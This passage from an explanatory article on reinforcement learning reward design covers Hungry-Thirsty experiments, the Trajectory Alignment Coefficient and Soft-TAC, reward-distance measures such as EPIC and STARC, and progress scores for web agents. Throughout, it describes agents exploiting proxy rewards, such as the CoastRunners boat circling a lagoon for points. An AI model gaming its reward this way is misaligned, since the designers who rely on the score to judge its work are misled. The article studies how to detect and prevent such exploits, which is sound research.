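where $h_r$ is everything that happens while the agent learns from reward $r$, $F$ is the true objective, and the average is over the environments that the agent might face. The reward's job is to guide learning, and the true objective's job is to judge the result. A small penalty for thirst tells the agent immediately that water is useful, which it would otherwise have to work out from meals many moves later.

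This is the strongest case for deliberate partial credit, but it applies only to a limited agent. With unlimited experience, Q-learning finds the best policy for whatever reward it is given, so rewarding the true objective would leave little to improve. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis therefore treat the choice of reward as a way to compensate for an agent's limits.

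To choose weights this way, the designer must also be able to measure the true objective, because Singh and colleagues found the 0.04 penalty by testing thousands of rewards against it. Barto also co-wrote the textbook that warns against rewarding captured pieces in chess. That warning is compatible with this search because it concerns subgoals that a designer picks by judgement, while the search kept only the credit that raised the true score.

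### Four numbers that experts get wrong

Most designers cannot test thousands of rewards. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. To test how well trial and error works, the researchers asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in a smaller version of Hungry-Thirsty, with 16 squares and games of 200 turns. The experts chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the four reward weights.

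Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they wanted. And 68% *overfit* the reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. To define this term, let $M(r, D)$ be the average true score of agents that learn from reward $r$ under a set of learning conditions $D$. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to the conditions $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ with

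$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad\text{but}\quad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D)$$

where $D$ is the wider range of conditions that the designer cares about.

In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues scored more than 5,000 rewards under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. The rankings under different conditions were largely uncorrelated. One reason may be that changing the discount factor can reverse which plan earns more, as it did in the invented boat race.

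This result limits how far a designer can apply Singh and colleagues' argument. An optimal reward is by definition optimal for a particular agent, so it may be a poor choice for another.

Booth and colleagues attribute many of the experts' mistakes to a misunderstanding of how rewards work. The experts tended to rate how good each state was compared with the others, but the agent adds up these ratings over the whole game. For example, an expert might give a small positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because that is better than being both. The agent can then collect that reward on every turn it spends beside the water.

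Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, trained agents on 17 rewards based on those people wrote for this game. The table shows four of these rewards, with the average number of fed turns per game at the end of training.

| Hungry, thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Fed, thirsty | Fed, not thirsty | Fed turns, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 49.7 |
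| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 30.8 |
| −0.05 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| −5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 5 | 1.2 |

All 17 rewards fit the pattern in the second column. Twelve gave zero or a negative number for being hungry but not thirsty, and their agents averaged between 30 and 52 fed turns. The other five gave a positive number, and their agents averaged fewer than two fed turns.

The third reward in the table gives more points for eating regularly than for staying by the water. An agent that stays by the water for the whole game earns at most 200 × 0.2 = 40 points. In one layout of the grid, the best policy averages about 96 fed turns, so it earns at least 96 − 104 × 0.05, or about 91. Even so, the agents almost never ate. They presumably found the water first and lost points when they left it, before they had learned what food was worth. An agent may therefore fail to learn a good policy even when that policy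 earns the most reward.

The reward in the first row is the obvious reward multiplied by ten. The obvious reward did very badly for Singh and colleagues, but here only one of the other 16 rewards did better than the scaled version. The two experiments used different grids, training and reward sizes, so this is another sign that a ranking of rewards does not hold under different conditions.

### Ranking games instead of reading weights

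It is hard to look at four numbers and predict what an agent will do with them. It is easier to watch two games and say which one is better. Muslimani and colleagues use such judgements to check a reward before training. A person who knows the task compares pairs of games, the reward ranks the same pairs by their returns, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the two agree. It is a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

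$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only by the person. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.8 means the person and the reward agree on 90% of pairs.

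Take four invented games of Hungry-Thirsty and the reward from the third row of the table.

| Game | Fed turns | Hungry, not thirsty | Hungry, thirsty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 94.5 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 150 | 26.5 |
| C | 6 | 174 | 20 | 39.8 |
| D | 6 | 14 | 180 | −0.2 |

A person who cares only about fed turns ranks A first and B second, and ties C with D. The reward agrees about four pairs (A–B, A–C, A–D and B–D), reverses B–C, and separates C from D. This gives

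$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{4 - 1}{\sqrt{5 \times 6}} \approx 0.55$$

The obvious reward gets a coefficient of 1 because it ranks the first five pairs correctly and, like the person, ties C with D.

The person can also compare gambles between games, which reveal faults that single games cannot. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These numbers rank the three outcomes sensibly. But a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so it scores higher than staying parked, and most people would not rank it that way. One of the six pairs is therefore reversed, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 to fix the ranking.

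Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the two games in each pair start from the same conditions, as expected from the shaping theorem. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the coefficient either. However, the proofs assume that games never end. When games differ in length, adding a positive constant to each turn's reward favours the longer ones and can change the ranking.

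People cannot rank thousands of games, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how well scores from a small sample agree with scores from a large one. They scored 54 reward functions on small sets of games and on a set of 1,200. The average rank correlation between the small-sample and large-sample scores was 0.83 with 12 games and 0.93 with 25.

They then asked 11 practitioners to choose the better of two rewards, four times under each of three conditions. The participants could always see the numbers in both rewards, a ranking of 12 games and video clips of those games. With only this information, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. When they also saw each reward's coefficient, they chose that reward 93% of the time, and a chart of the two rankings raised this to 95%.

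Muslimani and colleagues report the improvement as 41%. This is a relative increase: the number of correct choices rose from roughly 29 to 41 out of 44, an absolute gain of about 28 percentage points.

The test favoured the coefficient in two ways. First, the true objective stood in for a human expert in ranking the 12 games, so the ranking contained no human error. Second, the two rewards in each pair were very different. In 11 of the 12 pairs, only one reward gave a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, so a participant who knew to avoid that could have chosen correctly without help. But without the coefficient, 55% of the participants did no better than chance, so the fault was evidently hard to see in the numbers.

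### Eight weights for a lunar lander

Writing a reward function is harder than choosing between two existing ones. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. Four weights apply to changes in the lander's distance from the pad, speed, tilt and leg contact with the ground. The other four apply to firing the side engine, firing the main engine, crashing and landing safely.

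One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of clips, and each participant saw 15 of them. Whenever a participant changed a weight, a program showed the new returns for both clips in every pair. Six participants also saw the coefficient, which summarizes how well the weights agree with the expert's judgments. The other five lacked only that number and could still check the agreement from the returns.

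The researchers trained agents on each participant's final reward and measured how often they touched down on the pad in 125 attempts. The average was 0.63 for the participants who saw the coefficient and 0.20 for those who did not. The individual results were much more uneven:

| Coefficient, not shown | Landings on the pad | Coefficient, shown | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0% | 0.42 | 0% |
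| 0.41 | 0% | 0.62 | 100% |
| 0.61 | 0% | 0.73 | 17% |
| 0.64 | 99% | 0.75 | 60% |
| 0.68 | 0% | 0.76 | 100% |
| | | 0.81 | 99% |

Muslimani and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042 from a one-sided test that compares the ranks of the results. There are 462 ways to split these 11 results into groups of five and six, and in 21 of them the group of five ranks at least as low as it did in the study. This gives an exact p-value of 0.045, close to the published figure. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that seeing the coefficient does harm, gives 0.09. The study is encouraging, but its statistical significance depends on one participant's result. If the participant who reached 17% had reached 0%, even the one-sided value would have been 0.11.

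The table also shows how closely the coefficient tracks the landing rate. Across all 11 rewards, Kendall's tau-b between the two is about 0.51. Rewards with higher coefficients tend to have higher landing rates, but one with a coefficient of 0.68 never produced a good landing and one with a coefficient of 0.62 always did.

Those two rewards were similar. Both gave 10 for a safe landing, −10 for a crash and 1 for leg contact, and both had the same weight for distance. The one that failed penalised tilt ten times as heavily and subtracted 0.1 each time the lander fired an engine, so 200 firings would cancel the 20-point difference between landing and crashing. This engine penalty may explain the failure, although no one has tested the two differences separately.

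The reward behind the 17% had a different problem: it was so sparse that agents had trouble learning from it. The participant gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. The reward still had a high coefficient, 0.73, because it ranked most pairs as the expert did. The coefficient measures whether a reward ranks games correctly but not how easily an agent can learn from it, and making learning easier was the reason for using partial credit.

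Participants who saw the coefficient reported about 30% less mental workload but still changed their weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for the others.

### Driving styles in Gran Turismo 7

To avoid all this tuning, Muslimani and colleagues had a program learn the weights. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for gradual adjustment, because it changes only when a pair switches order. They replaced it with a smooth version, Soft-TAC:

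$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big)\big]$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two games, and $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if the person prefers the second. The constant $\alpha$ sets how sharply the function responds to a difference in returns.

The usual method, which Ibarz and colleagues used for Atari, keeps correcting a pair that the reward ranks wrongly, however large the error. Soft-TAC almost gives up on such pairs. When the reward ranks a pair wrongly by 5 points and $\alpha = 1$, the pull on the difference in returns is 0.99 under the usual method and about 0.0002 under Soft-TAC. This protects the weights from mistaken labels. The drawback is that a confident error may also be the first sign of an exploit. If a learned reward rated circling in the lagoon far above finishing the race, a person's objection would barely change the weights.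 (Muslimani and colleagues prove that wrong labels cannot move the optimum if each label is more likely right than wrong, but only as $\alpha$ grows without limit, and they used $\alpha = 1$.)

They tested the method in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator. For solo racing, the program used 1,429 comparisons that favoured the shorter lap time to learn how much to reward progress along the track. The comparisons used 19 cars, and the evaluation used all 552 in the game.

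| Reward | Weight on progress | Average lap, in seconds | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 | 5.0 |
| Learned, usual method | 0.5 | 277.7 | 11.0 |
| Learned, Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 | 1.2 |

A second experiment aimed to produce aggressive or timid driving against 19 opponents. From 118 comparisons, Soft-TAC learned a weight of 2.7 on overtaking and almost no penalty for collisions for the aggressive style. For the timid style, it learned no reward for overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4. The aggressive agents overtook far more often than the timid ones and finished higher, but they also collided and left the track more often.

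The aggressive agents hit other cars and left the track significantly more often than agents trained with the default reward, but did not attempt significantly more overtaking or finish higher. Collisions and leaving the track had counted as signs of aggression in the labels, and the agents reproduced them without gaining the racing advantage that aggression is supposed to bring.

In simpler tasks too, agents trained on learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. In Lunar Lander, agents landed on the pad 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with the usual method, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agents trained on the game's own reward landed there 100% of the time. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earned a true return of about 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 2,540 when it trained on the true reward.

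### Measuring the distance to a known true reward

If someone has written down the true reward, a designer can compare the proxy with it directly using EPIC (Gleave et al., 2021), DARD (Wulfe et al., 2022) or STARC (Skalse et al., 2024). Simply subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading, because two rewards can look very different and still favour the same behaviour. Each method therefore removes differences of that kind before comparing the rewards.

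EPIC removes potential-based shaping. For a move $a$ from state $s$ to $s'$, it replaces the reward with

$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random states and moves. If the reward includes a shaping term, its potentials cancel in this expression, as they do around a loop. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which also ignores differences of scale. A correlation of 0.98, for example, gives a distance of 0.1.

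EPIC picks the random states independently, so its averages include transitions that are impossible in the game, such as jumping from the food to the water in one move. A learned reward may be meaningless for these transitions. DARD uses a model of the game's rules to keep the averages close to transitions that can happen. STARC also removes differences in how a reward is spread over the possible results of a move, since only the average affects the return. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them.

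A small EPIC distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by following the best policy for the proxy. The limit is looser if the policies often make transitions that were rare in the sample. The case for DARD is mainly experimental. For learned rewards, it predicted the performance of trained agents better than EPIC did.

STARC has the strongest guarantee. Suppose an agent switches to a policy that the proxy rates at least as highly as the old one. The loss in true return is then at most

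$$U \times d \times (J_{\max} - J_{\min})$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance, $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible true returns, and $U$ is a constant that depends on the game but not on the rewards. There is also a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such switch does serious harm. Almost no proxy is strictly unhackable, but a designer can live with a hackable one if the worst possible loss is small.

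Muslimani and colleagues object that designers rarely have a true reward to compare with, unless they are modifying an existing one. Even when they do, the distance does not measure how easy a proxy is to learn from. The true objective is at distance zero from itself, so all three methods would rank it above the reward that worked best for Singh and colleagues' agents.

### High progress that ends in failure

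Another check is to measure how often an agent with a high progress score goes on to succeed. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* for agents that carry out tasks on simulated websites, such as buying a wireless mouse for under $30. The reward for these tasks has the same form as partial credit in a game.

Each task has a list of conditions that a successful agent must meet, such as putting the right product in the cart. The progress score $\Psi$ is the weighted share of conditions met, from 0 to 1. For each step, the agent receives

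$$\text{success} + 0.5\,(\Psi_{\text{new}} - \Psi_{\text{old}}) - 0.2 \times \text{rejected change} - 0.01$$

where success is 1 when the task is complete and a rejected change is an invalid attempt to alter the site's records.

This resembles potential-based shaping but leaves out the discount factor, which is 0.99 in training, and lets the agent keep its progress reward when the task ends. Moving back and forth still loses reward, because making progress and undoing it gains at most 0.5 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.005, while the penalties for the two steps total about 0.02. But an agent that stops at 80% progress keeps 0.4 points, compared with 1.5 for finishing, before step penalties.

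Zhang and colleagues compared this score with two others. One gave credit for visible activity such as clicking and filling in forms. The other was a language model's estimate of progress from what was on the page. For each score they measured the *high-progress failure rate*:

$$\Pr(\text{task failed} \mid \text{progress} > 0.8)$$

They chart the rates instead of listing them, and report a much lower rate for the score based on the site's records than for the other two. The language model overestimated progress when a page looked right but the records behind it were wrong. On one faulty website they examined, the "Add to cart" button changed the page but put nothing in the cart.

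Even with a good score, some attempts that score above 0.8 should fail. Zhang and colleagues report that their score is close to *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of attempts with a progress score of 0.7 succeed. If a score were perfectly calibrated, attempts above 0.8 would still fail up to 20% of the time. A failure rate above 20% would show that the score overstates an agent's chances near the end of a task.

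Agents trained with partial credit also completed more tasks on websites they had not seen before, 58.7% compared with 42.6% for agents rewarded only for finishing. On websites with faults, however, partial credit could lead to more attempts that made a lot of progress and then failed.

### Behaviour that is missing from the sample

Most of these checks depend on a sample of behaviour, which cannot include an exploit that no one has found. If a designer of CoastRunners had ranked 12 ordinary races and their scores gave the same order, the coefficient would have been 1. If the sample also included one game in the lagoon, with the highest score but the designer's lowest ranking, all 12 new pairs would disagree and the coefficient would fall to (66 − 12)/78, or about 0.69.

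In a larger sample, the same exploit is harder to notice. If a single lagoon game joins $n$ ordinary races, the coefficient is

$$\frac{n-3}{n+1}$$

With 99 races, it is 0.96, well above the best result in the Lunar Lander study. An agent trained on the score would still go to the lagoon, because training favours the highest-scoring game, however rare it was in the sample. A designer should therefore also look at the games that the reward ranks highest, especially those that a person ranks low.

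The other measures have related limits. EPIC's guarantee weakens when the agent makes transitions that were rare in the sample. Zhang and colleagues took their attempts from partly trained agents, which may not yet have found the easiest way to raise the progress score. Roussel's check of tile credit in Wordle had a similar gap because neither player was trying to collect tiles. STARC's bound covers every policy, but calculating it requires the true reward.

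Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking games that differ as much as possible, such as games played by partly trained agents with different rewards. This helps only if some of those agents behave like the one that later exploits the reward. The 12 games in their Hungry-Thirsty study came from agents trained on the true objective, so they ranged from poor to good play, but none showed an agent trying to exploit the rewards under test.

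A more direct response is to train an agent on the proxy, add its games to the sample and rank them all again. A similar process protected Ibarz and colleagues' agents in Atari while labelling continued. However, the reward is then no longer checked before training, and the process has to be repeated for each stronger agent. Booth and colleagues also point to a method by He and Dragan (2021) that searches for environments where a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer, who can then revise the reward.

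*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the designer's reward as evidence about the true objective rather than as the objective itself. This evidence comes from a particular training environment, so it gives little information about situations that did not arise there. Suppose a designer rewards a boat for hitting targets on a course where the targets only line the route. A designer who cared about the targets and one who cared about finishing could both have written that reward. On a new course with a lagoon, an agent that uses this method considers both possibilities and avoids plans that would be bad under either, so it has a reason not to circle in the lagoon even if no one has seen a boat do so. In the paper's experiments, the method helped reduce side effects and reward hacking.

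Booth and colleagues found some support for the assumption behind this method, since their experts treated rewards as rough indications of what they wanted. But the method also assumes that the designer's reward works well in the training environment. If the training course had included the lagoon, as it did in CoastRunners, the method would have treated circling as what the designer wanted.
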